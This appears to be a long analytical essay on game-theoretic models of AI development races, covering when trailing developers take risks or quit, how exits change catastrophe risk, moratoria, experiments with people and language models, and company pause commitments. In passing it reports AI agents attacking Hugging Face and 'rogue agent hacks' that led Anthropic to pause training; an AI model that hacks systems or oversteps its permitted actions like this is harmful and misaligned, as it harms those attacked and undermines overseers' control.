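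Fudenberg and Koh recognise that a close second might matter almost as much as the leader. In an extension, they let the hazard rise with the number of firms still advancing. The upper bound then depends on the hazard when only one firm is active, because the proof begins with the last firm. The extra hazard from a second firm therefore doesn't lower the bound. If having two active firms doubled the hazard in the shared-market example, the bound would remain at 3.5 years, but the risk of catastrophe if both firms kept advancing until then would rise from 78 to 95 percent.

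They also suggest that stopping first might backfire in such a model. A firm that stops makes the race less dangerous for those still in it, which could encourage them to continue longer. This is a conjecture, and the proven bound still limits how far the remaining firms would go.

The September model depends on the assumption in a different way. When the leader is at the safety threshold, a laggard racing to catch up is still below it, so the laggard is safe as long as it can use the leader's safety knowledge. If the leader doesn't share that knowledge, the laggard's catch-up may be dangerous. If both firms are above the threshold, counting only the leader's hazard leaves out the hazard from the laggard's system.

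A catastrophe could also depend on the combined activity of all developers. *Threatening Thresholds?* (Diekert, 2015) models players who share a natural resource that collapses if their total use in any period exceeds an unknown threshold. The players know that the initial level of use is safe, and if increasing it is worthwhile, they do so only once. Diekert notes that the threat of a shared catastrophe can help players coordinate even when nobody can enforce an agreement. Small users count towards the total, so if AI risk worked this way, a lagging developer's activity would be directly dangerous.

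Gan, whose model otherwise lets a catastrophe start at any company, considers an ideal form of open source in which every company immediately publishes everything it learns about making systems more capable. All companies then work from the same frontier, and none lags behind. Because no company can get ahead and each bears all the hazard that its own research adds, they slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish, so actual open-source releases would restrain a race much less.

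## When a trailing developer takes risks and when it gives up

If every developer's work is dangerous, a trailing developer that stays in the race could win, but its own accidents could destroy what it would gain if a rival succeeded safely. Its best choice depends on how likely its project is to end the race safely and on how much it minds losing.

### When staying in the race is worthwhile

Take the additive model, with the leader as developer 1 and the laggard as developer 2, and use the payoffs from the Armstrong model. The laggard gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if the leader does and 0 after a catastrophe. If the laggard quits, only the leader can end the race, so the laggard's expected payoff is

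(1 − e) × a₁/(a₁ + h₁).

If the laggard stays, its expected payoff is

(a₂ + (1 − e)a₁) / (a₁ + h₁ + a₂ + h₂).

This is a weighted average of the payoff from quitting and a₂/(a₂ + h₂), the share of the races ended by the laggard's project that end safely. The average is higher than the payoff from quitting only if that share is higher too. The laggard should therefore stay if

a₂/(a₂ + h₂) > (1 − e) × a₁/(a₁ + h₁).

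In the earlier example, 91 percent of the races that the leader ends would end safely. For the laggard, with a success rate of 0.10 and a hazard rate of 0.05, the figure is 67 percent, so it stays in the race if its enmity is above 0.27. If its success rate falls to 0.01 while its hazard rate stays the same, only 17 percent of the races it ends would end safely, and it stays only if its enmity is above 0.82.

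Under winner-only risk, the laggard stays in the race if s₂ > (1 − e)s₁, where s is the probability that a developer's finished system is safe. This condition doesn't depend on how far behind the laggard is. A distant laggard rarely finishes first, but its work can cause harm only when it does. If the success rate in the example falls to 0.01 and the hazard shrinks in proportion, the laggard still stays in at any enmity above 0.27.

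A trailing developer with no enmity keeps competing only if its project is more likely than the leader's to end the race safely. One with an enmity of 1 never quits, however dangerous its work, because it gets nothing from the leader's success.

### Costs, impatience and the leader's reaction

The test leaves out the cost of the work. At an enmity of 0.5, staying in the race raises the laggard's expected payoff from 0.455 to 0.500 if its success rate is 0.10, but only to 0.460 if both its rates are a tenth as high. Staying is worthwhile for the first laggard if the work costs no more than 3.2 percent of the value of a safe victory per year, but for the second only if it costs no more than 0.3 percent. A distant laggard may therefore give up even under winner-only risk, because its small chance of winning isn't worth the expense.

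Discounting has the opposite effect. With a discount rate r, the right-hand side of the test becomes (1 − e) × a₁/(a₁ + h₁ + r), which is smaller. At a rate of 0.05, the enmity needed to stay falls from 0.27 to 0.20 for the first laggard in the example, and from 0.82 to 0.80 for the one with a success rate of 0.01 and an unchanged hazard. Quitting makes the race last longer, so an impatient laggard gives less weight to the leader's eventual success. This assumes that the years before the race ends have no value of their own. If they do, the laggard has a reason to quit, because removing a dangerous project lengthens that period on average.

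The test also assumes that the leader works the same way whether or not the laggard stays. But a close rival can make a leader less careful, as it does in the Armstrong model. If the leader would halve its hazard after the laggard quit, the enmity needed for the laggard to stay would rise from 0.27 to 0.40.

### How much extra danger a laggard accepts

A laggard that stays may be able to take a shortcut that raises both its success rate and its hazard rate. The shortcut is worthwhile if

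extra success / (extra success + extra hazard) > current expected payoff.

A developer with poor prospects therefore accepts worse shortcuts than one with good prospects. The table applies this rule to the original leader and laggard, showing the largest increase in hazard that each would accept for a 0.01 increase in its success rate.

| Enmity | Laggard | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
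| 0.6 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.037 | 0.004 |

At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard would accept a shortcut almost four times as likely to cause a catastrophe as to bring success. The equally hostile leader would accept only about a tenth as much extra hazard, because it already has a good chance of winning.

### Capable laggards in a hostile race

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states competing for a military or political advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, with a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can also wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level in each period, so the shortcuts open to it depend on what it has learned.

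A more capable version is more likely to win, but a version at the limit of a state's knowledge is more dangerous than one the state understands better. An attempt can win, cause a disaster, or fail harmlessly, and the race continues only after a harmless failure. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and wins safely. Each payoff is the Armstrong payoff minus 1, which doesn't change any state's choices.

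Either state can cause a disaster without having won, so this is not a winner-only model. It also differs from the additive model, because here research is harmless and only attempts to deploy the technology are dangerous.

The draft's main chart compares a race in which the states are at levels 2 and 1 with one in which both are at level 2. It assumes a disaster risk of 11 percent per attempt at the limit of a state's knowledge and 1 percent for a version one level below. The chance of learning more is 1 percent per period, and each attempt with the level 2 version has a 25 percent chance of settling the race, by victory or disaster. Suppose that this chance is 14 percent for the level 1 version. The lowest-risk equilibrium is then as follows:

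| Enmity | Behaviour while one state is behind | Total risk with one behind | Total risk if tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Both wait | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | Both wait | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.50 | The leader deploys the level 1 version and the laggard waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.90 | Both deploy the level 1 version | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity (e) of 0.9, the laggard gambles even though 79 percent of the races it ends would end in disaster. The laggard's project ends the race safely 21 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the leader's. By the additive test, gambling is therefore worthwhile if 0.21 > (1 − e) × 0.93, which means an enmity above 0.77. The model's exact threshold is about 0.79, because a laggard that waits has a small chance of catching up.

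If the laggard catches up, it understands the level 1 version and can deploy it with a 1 percent risk of disaster instead of 11 percent, so the total risk falls steeply in the last row. In the two middle rows, the laggard was waiting, and catching up gives it a version it is willing to use. The total risk therefore rises, though by much less than it falls in the hostile race. This difference in size comes from one set of values, but Stafford and colleagues prove a more general result. Under certain conditions on the disaster risks and the speed of learning, a tie is safer than a gap if both enmity and the level 1 version's chance of settling the race are high enough.

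A trailing developer whose technology almost never works won't take risks, even if it is very hostile. As its technology improves, it may go through a dangerous stage in which it can win only by being reckless. The leader may respond by deploying a riskier version of its own technology, partly to end the race before the trailing developer causes a disaster.

Safety research can also lead a laggard to take risks. In one of the draft's examples, with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard waits when its attempts would carry a disaster risk of 17 to 20 percent. If research lowers that risk to just below 17 percent, both states deploy the most capable versions they can at every stage, and the total risk jumps. Further safety improvements then reduce the total risk.

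Other countries could make a hostile race safer by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard stops trying. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating either as a general rule, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. Their model doesn't count effort against a state's payoff, so a state never drops out because continuing takes too much effort. If a race could end with the laggard giving up, they expect that both sides would cut the most corners around the time it was about to give up.

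### When each side prefers a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two states would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Each state either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to take full precautions. Only the winner's choice affects the risk. A contest function determines who wins, and racing gives a state a boost equal to 0.15 units of capability.

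The payoffs are 1 for a safe victory, 1 − W for a rival's safe victory and −C for a catastrophe. W is the winner's advantage, and C is the harm from losing control of the technology, relative to the value of a safe victory. The last parameter, σ, is the level of technological uncertainty, and a higher σ makes a lead in capability less decisive. Roussel and colleagues plot their results for a W of 1 or 0.7 and a σ of 0.1 or 0.2.

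Take a frontrunner that is 0.2 ahead in capability. If both states make the same choice, it wins 88 percent of the time when σ is 0.1 and 73 percent when σ is 0.2. The formulas in the paper's appendix give these minimum values of C for each state to pause:

| W | σ | Frontrunner pauses even if the laggard races | Laggard pauses if the frontrunner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
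| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

The frontrunner pauses more readily because it will probably win anyway, so racing would mostly make its own victory more dangerous. With the values in the first row, both states race if C is below 1.4, and both pause if it is above 3.6. In between, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, which the paper calls "Subversion".

If the states are level, with the same W and σ, both race when C is below 1.6 and both pause when it is above 8.9. Between those values, each will pause if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.

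This model repeats the winner-only result that being further behind does not by itself give a laggard a reason to pause. As the gap grows, the cost needed to make the laggard pause rises from 3.6 and levels off near 4.2. Racing makes a very weak state about four and a half times as likely to win, and the danger racing adds matters only if that state wins.

Making a catastrophe much worse than defeat has the same effect as lowering enmity. If we rescale the payoffs so that a catastrophe is worth 0 and a safe victory is worth 1, enmity becomes W/(1 + C). On this scale, in the first row of the table, the frontrunner pauses when enmity is below about 0.43, and the laggard pauses when it is below about 0.22.

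A "pause" in the model is also milder than a ban, because when both states pause, one of them still finishes first and wins safely. The model therefore shows when states would accept full precautions, but not when they would accept a ban on building superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer to being met than people assume, since expert statements, polls and new government safety institutes suggest growing concern about losing control. That evidence shows which way C may be moving, but not whether governments put it at 1 or at 10, which we need to know to apply the thresholds.

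### The evolutionary race game

The experiments on falling behind grew out of the game by Han and colleagues, in which an unsafe developer risks a setback of its own. The virtual players in that game meet in pairs and tend to copy the strategies of those who earn more, rather than calculating the best strategy. Some always play safe, some always play unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

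Suppose unsafe players work s times as fast as safe ones and suffer a setback with probability p. In a short race, the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way. Two unsafe players reach the prize s times sooner but keep it only with probability 1 − p, so they do better than two safe players if p is below 1 − 1/s. When s is 1.5, this threshold is 33 percent.

Unsafe play still spreads when p is below 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent, because an unsafe player that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. When p is between 33 and 78 percent, the population becomes unsafe even though everyone would be better off if all played safe. With five players in each race instead of two, the upper limit rises to 94 percent, because one unsafe player can beat all the safe ones.

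These limits don't change if a setback also ruins the safe opponent, because in a short race a safe player that meets an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has little else to lose. But in a very long race, where regular earnings matter more than the prize, sharing the setback makes unsafe play more attractive. With the main example's payoffs and no chance of detection, the risk must then exceed 50 percent, instead of 25 percent, for players who copy their opponent to do better than those who are always unsafe.

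Even this version differs from a race in which every developer's work can cause catastrophe, because an unsafe player faces only its own risk of a setback, whether or not its opponent is also unsafe.

### How people respond to falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han tested a similar game on people recruited online. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player who had advanced furthest won 100 units, worth £2. Players also earned a little in each round, and more if they played unsafe. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

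Both of the experimenters' preregistered predictions failed. People played unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum setback risk was 60 or 90 percent. Those who took more risk in a separate gambling task were no more likely to play unsafe in the race. A third group, added later with a maximum risk of 10 percent, played unsafe 64 percent of the time.

The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analysis. The clearest is that people copied each other. In the fullest regression, a player who had just played safe had 83 percent higher odds of playing unsafe next if the opponent had just played unsafe rather than safe. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

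The evidence that falling behind leads people to take risks is much weaker, although the paper's title states it as the main result. When both players had just played safe, being one step further behind was associated with 34 percent higher odds of playing unsafe, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in the regression without each player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated odds of playing unsafe again were lower for those further behind. In simpler regressions with a single effect of position, people who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to play unsafe.

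The rules gave losing players another reason to play unsafe. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could earn more from unsafe moves at no risk. An unsafe move by a player who is behind may therefore be an attempt to catch up or a way to earn more while losing.

When the maximum risk is 90 percent, staying behind can be the best response to an opponent who always plays unsafe. A player who starts safe and then copies this opponent stays half a step behind, never faces a setback, and earns about 17 units on average. A player who is also unsafe from the start ties for first place but keeps only about 7 units on average, because a setback is likely. Under a shared hazard, staying just behind would not protect a player from setbacks.

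### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the two-player game and compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and from 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

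Individual people also varied more than the copies of any one model. A computer program sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play, and people showed all eleven. Three mostly safe patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games. GPT-5.4-nano's average, 54 percent, was nearly the same as people's, but over half of its games fit none of the patterns.

Two models also played in groups of three to five. GPT-5-nano played unsafe in 33 percent of its decisions when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rates were much closer, at 87 and 84 percent.

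When the researchers told GPT-5-nano that it was running a company whose boss liked taking risks, the pattern reversed, and the model made unsafe moves 50 percent of the time in last place and 63 percent of the time in the lead. Pham and colleagues point out that unsafe moves are faster, so a player inclined to make them is more likely to take the lead. The reversal therefore doesn't show that being ahead made the model choose unsafe moves more often, and the original pattern may not show the effect of falling behind either.

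It is also unclear how well the seven models followed the game. In a test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22 percent of the time. None of the seven models took this test.

In both studies, a setback affected only the player who suffered it, so neither study can show how players would act under a shared hazard, including whether a trailing player would take more risks if the leader's carelessness already threatened it. They also can't test when a trailing player gives up, since playing safe still meant moving forward. To test the stay-or-quit condition, an experiment would need a disaster that wiped out both players and became more likely with each unsafe move by either one. It would also need to let a player quit and still receive something if the other finished safely.

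## What changes when a trailing developer drops out

A trailing developer decides whether to quit by comparing its own payoffs, but its exit also changes the danger for everyone else. It can do so in four ways:

- The developer's own work stops causing accidents.
- The leader faces less pressure and may take more care.
- The remaining developers become more likely to finish first.
- The developer's staff and computing power become available to somebody else.

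A developer that drops out can no longer cause accidents itself, which can only lower the risk. Each of the other changes can raise or lower the risk, depending on which developers remain.

### When only the winner's system is dangerous

Suppose three teams in the Armstrong model have an enmity of 1 and publicly known capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The leader's precautions equal its lead over the second team, which is 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If the second team drops out, the leader is 0.5 ahead of its nearest rival, so its precautions rise to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50 percent. If the third team drops out instead, the risk stays at 80 percent.

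All of this benefit comes from lower pressure on the leader, since the second team was never going to win. The size of the benefit depends on the third team's capability. If that were 0.65 instead of 0.4, the second team's exit would raise the leader's precautions only from 0.2 to 0.25.

The second team may even gain by leaving. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader's precautions rise from 0.4 to 1 when the second team leaves. The second team values a rival's safe victory at 0.5, so its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.5. But this works only if the leader believes the exit is final. Once the leader had taken full precautions, the second team could come back, win with precautions just under 0.8 and get a payoff of almost 0.8.

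If each team knows only its own capability, an exit can make the race more dangerous. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 4, going from three teams to two raises the risk from 3.1 to 4.7 percent, because a weak, careless team now has to beat only one rival. This result applies if the team that leaves is as likely to be strong as weak.

### When every developer's work is dangerous

In the additive model, whether an exit lowers the risk depends on how the developer that leaves compares with those that stay. Let A and H be the total success rate and total hazard rate of the developers that stay, and let a and h be the rates of the one that may leave. The odds of a catastrophe against a safe finish are (H + h)/(A + a) with that developer in the race and H/A without it. Its exit therefore lowers the risk if

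H/A < (H + h)/(A + a).

Multiplying both sides by A(A + a) gives HA + Ha < HA + hA. Subtracting HA from both sides and dividing by Aa leaves

h/a > H/A.

An exit lowers the risk only if the departing developer has more hazard per unit of success than the remaining field.

In the earlier example, the laggard's ratio of hazard to success is 0.05/0.10, or 0.5, while the leader's is 0.1. The laggard's exit cuts the risk from 14.3 to 9.1 percent. If the laggard's hazard were 0.005, its ratio would be 0.05, and its exit would raise the risk from 8.4 to 9.1 percent.

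In 1,000 races of the original example, the exit prevents the 71 catastrophes that the laggard would have caused. The leader then finishes the 214 races that the laggard would have ended and causes a catastrophe in about 20 of them, so the total falls. With the more careful laggard, the exit prevents only 8 catastrophes, while the leader causes about 15 in the 160 races it takes over, so the total rises.

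Whether a trailing developer's exit raises or lowers the risk depends on the ratio of its hazard rate to its success rate. Its distance behind the leader doesn't affect the direction unless it changes that ratio. If both rates were a tenth as high, the exit would change the risk less, but in the same direction. The direction also depends on how dangerous the remaining developers are. If the leader's hazard were 0.50 instead of 0.05, the original laggard's exit would raise the risk from 48 to 50 percent, because the leader would be the more dangerous of the two.

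A laggard with no enmity would quit under exactly this condition. If its enmity is above 0.27, the original laggard stays in the race, even though quitting would reduce the risk by more than a third.

These figures assume that the leader's hazard stays the same after the exit. If the leader slows down or takes more care and its hazard falls to 0.03, the original laggard's exit lowers the risk to 5.7 percent. For the careful laggard, even a small response can reverse the result, since its exit lowers the risk if the leader reduces its hazard from 0.05 to below about 0.046.

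They also assume that quitting ends the laggard's hazard. A company could give up on winning and still run its dangerous systems for customers. If its hazard stayed the same, the risk would rise to 16.7 percent, as in the earlier table.

Under a frontier hazard, a laggard causes no accidents, so its exit matters mainly because of how the leader responds. In Fudenberg and Koh's shared-market example, the earlier the laggard stops, the earlier the leader stops.

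### Where the staff and computers go

In most race models, a developer's resources disappear when it drops out. In reality, its researchers will look for other jobs and its owners will want to sell or rent out its computers.

The risk can rise or fall depending on who gets them. Suppose the laggard in the additive example closes, which by itself would bring the risk down to 9.1 percent. The following outcomes are invented, but they show the range:

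| What happens to the laggard's resources | Risk |
|---|---|
| They raise the leader's success rate to 0.60 and its hazard to 0.06 | 9.1% |
| The leader uses them for safety work, which lowers its hazard to 0.04 | 7.4% |
| They go to two new companies, each with a success rate of 0.05 and a hazard of 0.05 | 20% |

In the last row, the new companies together are as likely to succeed as the laggard was but have twice its hazard, so its exit makes the race more dangerous.

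In the three-team Armstrong example, suppose the second team's staff join the leader and raise its capability from 0.9 to 1.1. The leader would then be 0.7 ahead of the third team, and the risk would fall to 30 percent. If the staff instead raised the third team's capability from 0.4 to 0.8, the gap would shrink to 0.1 and the risk would rise to 90 percent. This is a reason to prefer merging a team with the leader over closing it and letting its staff scatter among its rivals. Armstrong and colleagues consider a merger with the leader the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

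A deal in May 2026 shows that computing power can move quickly between competitors. SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, leased its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. According to Hajdari (2026), the deal gave Anthropic more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who called the deal a blow to the idea that xAI's Grok would remain a frontier model.

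However, xAI did not drop out. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Colossus 1's mixture of chips made it unsuitable for training Grok, and that Anthropic was using it to serve customers. Musk said xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. The lease could still speed up Anthropic's research by freeing other chips, since AI companies divide their computing power between customers and research.

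Musk also reserved the right to take the chips back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, according to Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026). A developer that leaves a race could use terms like these to demand safer behaviour from the leader. Willison worried that Anthropic's chip supply would be less secure because Musk himself would presumably decide what counted as harm.

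### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan studies a milder step than leaving the race. Three identical AI companies each devote 50 percent of their computing power to making their systems more capable, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. One then commits to a lower share, while its two rivals choose whatever share is best for themselves. The table compares this with a rule that imposes the same share on all three.

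| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one company holds back | Risk under a common rule | Part of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The three companies together would do best if each adopted a share of 0.06 percent. When only one company adopts it, most of the benefit comes from removing that company's own hazard. The risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if its rivals had kept their research at 50 percent. The rivals' slower pace accounts for only the last 4 percentage points of the drop.

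One company's restraint lowers the risk of catastrophe by 18 points, which is a large reduction, although Gan is right that it achieves much less than a common rule. It compares better when measured by cumulative hazard, where it achieves about 40 percent of what the common rule does.

Rivals don't always slow down in response. When one company holds back, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize. It therefore has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But each month of head start now also adds more to its chance of winning, which is a reason to speed up. For a small amount of restraint, Gan finds that rivals slow down if

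prize / value of a surviving company > N(N − 2),

where N is the number of companies, and speed up if the prize is smaller than that.

With two companies the threshold is 0, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, and with four it is 8. Restraint is therefore more likely to backfire in a crowded race, unless the winner's prize is very large. Gan's main example has three companies and a prize worth three times as much as a surviving company, so it is exactly at the threshold. In that example, a slight slowdown by one company would not change its rivals' speed, but the much larger slowdowns in the table do make them slow down.

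A company that held back in this model would still be in the race but would arrive years after the others. Gan also compares three racing companies with two. With two, each puts 11 percent of its computing power into research, and the risk is 53 percent. This comparison keeps the industry's total hazard the same at any given research share, so removing a company does not by itself reduce the hazard. The whole difference comes from weaker competition and from each company bearing a larger share of the danger it creates.

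The results depend on the assumption that the companies are identical and that each chooses one research share and keeps to it. A real company might cut its research and then speed up again when it saw its rivals pull ahead. It would have a reason to do so in Gan's model, because even if all three companies pledged to keep to the best common share, each would gain by breaking the pledge.

### Should a careful laboratory stay in the race?

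AI companies often argue that a careful developer does more good inside the race than outside it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In June 2026, Dawn quoted Anthropic as also arguing that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but accomplish much less than a coordinated pause.

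The additive model supports this argument for staying if the careful laboratory has less hazard per unit of success than the companies that would remain, and if its exit wouldn't make them much more careful. The argument depends heavily on the second condition. In the earlier example with a careful laggard, the leader would cancel the laboratory's whole contribution to safety if it reduced its own hazard by a little over 8 percent after the exit.

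*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's original aim as a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and makes others compete on safety. Suppose that the leader's hazard would rise from 0.05 to 0.06 without the careful laggard's example and published methods. Without the laggard, the risk would then be 10.7 percent instead of 8.4 percent, so the laggard should stay in the race.

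Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thought that competition makes every leading company invest too little in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. If so, a careful laboratory makes its rivals more dangerous by competing with them, and becomes less careful itself under the same pressure. Benton, who was about to join METR, also thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

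There is some evidence for both effects. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers leave. By September 2026, Amodei had concluded that companies had to slow the growth in capabilities as well as invest in risk prevention. This is a significant concession from a defender of the race to the top, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's exit would have made the race safer.

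In the Armstrong model, a careful laboratory in second place has less reason to stay in the race. When capabilities are public, that laboratory never wins, so its own precautions do not reduce the risk, and its presence makes the leader take fewer precautions. But the model leaves out safety research that the second-place laboratory could share with the leader.

A front-runner's exit may have a different effect, which depends on how close the remaining teams are in capability. If the most capable team left the three-team example, the winner's precautions would rise from 0.2 to 0.3, because the two remaining teams are further apart than the first two were. If the third team's capability were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the same exit would lower the winner's precautions to 0.1.

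Anthropic's argument does concern a front-runner. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. A company's interest in an argument is a reason to let somebody else judge whether that company is unusually careful, though it doesn't make the argument false. The exit condition gives another reason, because companies can't all be right if each believes that it is the careful one. Unless all developers have the same ratio of hazard to success, at least one must be more dangerous than the rest of the field, and its exit would lower the risk if nobody else changed their behaviour.

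In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (2026) says he made this kind of error, playing down his colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to continue the work he loved. His letter urges safety-minded employees, rather than whole companies, to leave. Their departure could make a company more dangerous if it kept racing without them, but it could also improve outside oversight if they went to work for an evaluator, as Benton did.

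Some people want a particular developer to stay in the race for reasons other than the risk of catastrophe. Amodei argues that refusing to build AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a similar fear among American companies and policymakers that slowing down alone would give China the lead. In the original additive example, the laggard's exit raises the leader's chance of a safe victory from 71 to 91 percent. Somebody with high enmity towards the leader could consider that a loss even though catastrophe becomes less likely.

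### Promises to stop or assist

OpenAI committed in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. It planned to settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

If OpenAI kept this promise, its exit would remove a source of accidents and reduce the pressure on the leader, and its staff and computers would go to a project it considered safe. The trigger could also be met early. On the first day of the race in the additive example, the leader has a 54 percent chance of finishing safely within two years, even with the laggard competing, so a laggard that kept the promise would leave immediately.

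OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was close enough to AGI and shared its values, which weakens the promise. A leader that couldn't predict that judgment would have little reason to take more care in advance.

It is unclear whether the promise still applies. The charter remained on OpenAI's website on June 24, 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement by OpenAI's chief executive, leaves the promise out. It mentions only an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. OpenAI may see it that way, but the new principles do not explicitly withdraw the promise. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted OpenAI's view that democratic governments, rather than companies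 acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company openly dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive explained the change by saying unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

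Anthropic's current policy makes some delays depend on its position in the race. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay to match competitors if it has strong evidence that all those with highly capable models have contained the risk.

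Anthropic's commitment for when it has a large lead resembles the Armstrong model, in which a leader takes more precautions when the next team is further behind. This suggests that a close rival's exit could make a leading company more careful. But the evidence is limited, because Anthropic judges the size of its own lead and can change the policy. The policy also leaves it free to pause in other circumstances.

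Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both said in January 2026 that they favoured a pause if every competitor joined. Their statements were weaker than either company's written promises. Neither man offered to stop alone or said what evidence of a rival's pause would be enough.

Fudenberg and Koh take these answers as a sign that each company would prefer to slow down only if its rivals did the same. In their model, a company has that preference when the hazard is high compared with the profit from further progress. When the hazard is low, it prefers to continue whatever its rivals do. The answers are consistent with a high hazard, but they are weak evidence for it because a company gives up nothing by stating a conditional preference.

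OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026 without a binding agreement. Nolan reports that OpenAI's pause in August lasted two weeks and Anthropic's lasted several weeks. These pauses show that a leading company can slow down briefly while its rivals stay in the race. They are much weaker evidence about whether a company would drop out, since each paused only part of its training and planned to keep competing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

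## How the length of the race changes total risk

Pauses and slower research both make a race longer. Whether that makes a catastrophe less likely depends on what developers do with the extra time and on how dangerous each extra month is.

Under winner-only risk, a longer race adds no risk in itself, because no catastrophe can happen until a developer finishes. The extra months matter only if developers use them to make the winner's system safer. Suppose a system finished after 18 months would have a 30 percent chance of failing, and each further month of safety work cuts that chance by a fiftieth of its current value. Finishing after 36 months would then reduce it to about 21 percent. Without the safety work, it would stay at 30 percent however long the race lasted.

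If work in progress is dangerous too, delay can do harm as well as good.

### State hazard and step hazard

State hazard builds up with each month that a system exists, and step hazard builds up with each gain in capability. Suppose a lorry is carrying unstable explosives along a bumpy road. If the explosives could go off at any time, the danger is a state hazard, and driving slowly increases it because the trip takes longer. If only a bump can set them off, the danger is a step hazard, and driving slowly doesn't increase it because the number of bumps is the same.

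The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, though it notes that some mentions are older than the book. Other writers call step risk "transition risk".

The following examples compare races of 18 and 36 months:

| Source of danger | Risk in 18 months | Risk in 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| State hazard of 2 percent a month | 30% | 51% |
| Step hazard of 0.36 in total | 30% | 30% |
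| The same step hazard, with safety learning | 21% | 15% |
| The same state hazard, with safety learning | 21% | 28% |

In the first row, the cumulative hazard is 0.02 × 18 = 0.36 in the short race and 0.72 in the long one. In the second row, it is 0.36 in both races, because the developers gain the same amount of capability either way.

The last two rows assume that safety research makes everything 5 percent less dangerous each month and that capability rises steadily. A longer race lowers step hazard, because the developers take most steps later, when they know more. It still raises state hazard, because the extra months add more danger than the extra knowledge removes. If each source contributed half of the danger, doubling the length of the race would raise the risk only from 21 to 22 percent.

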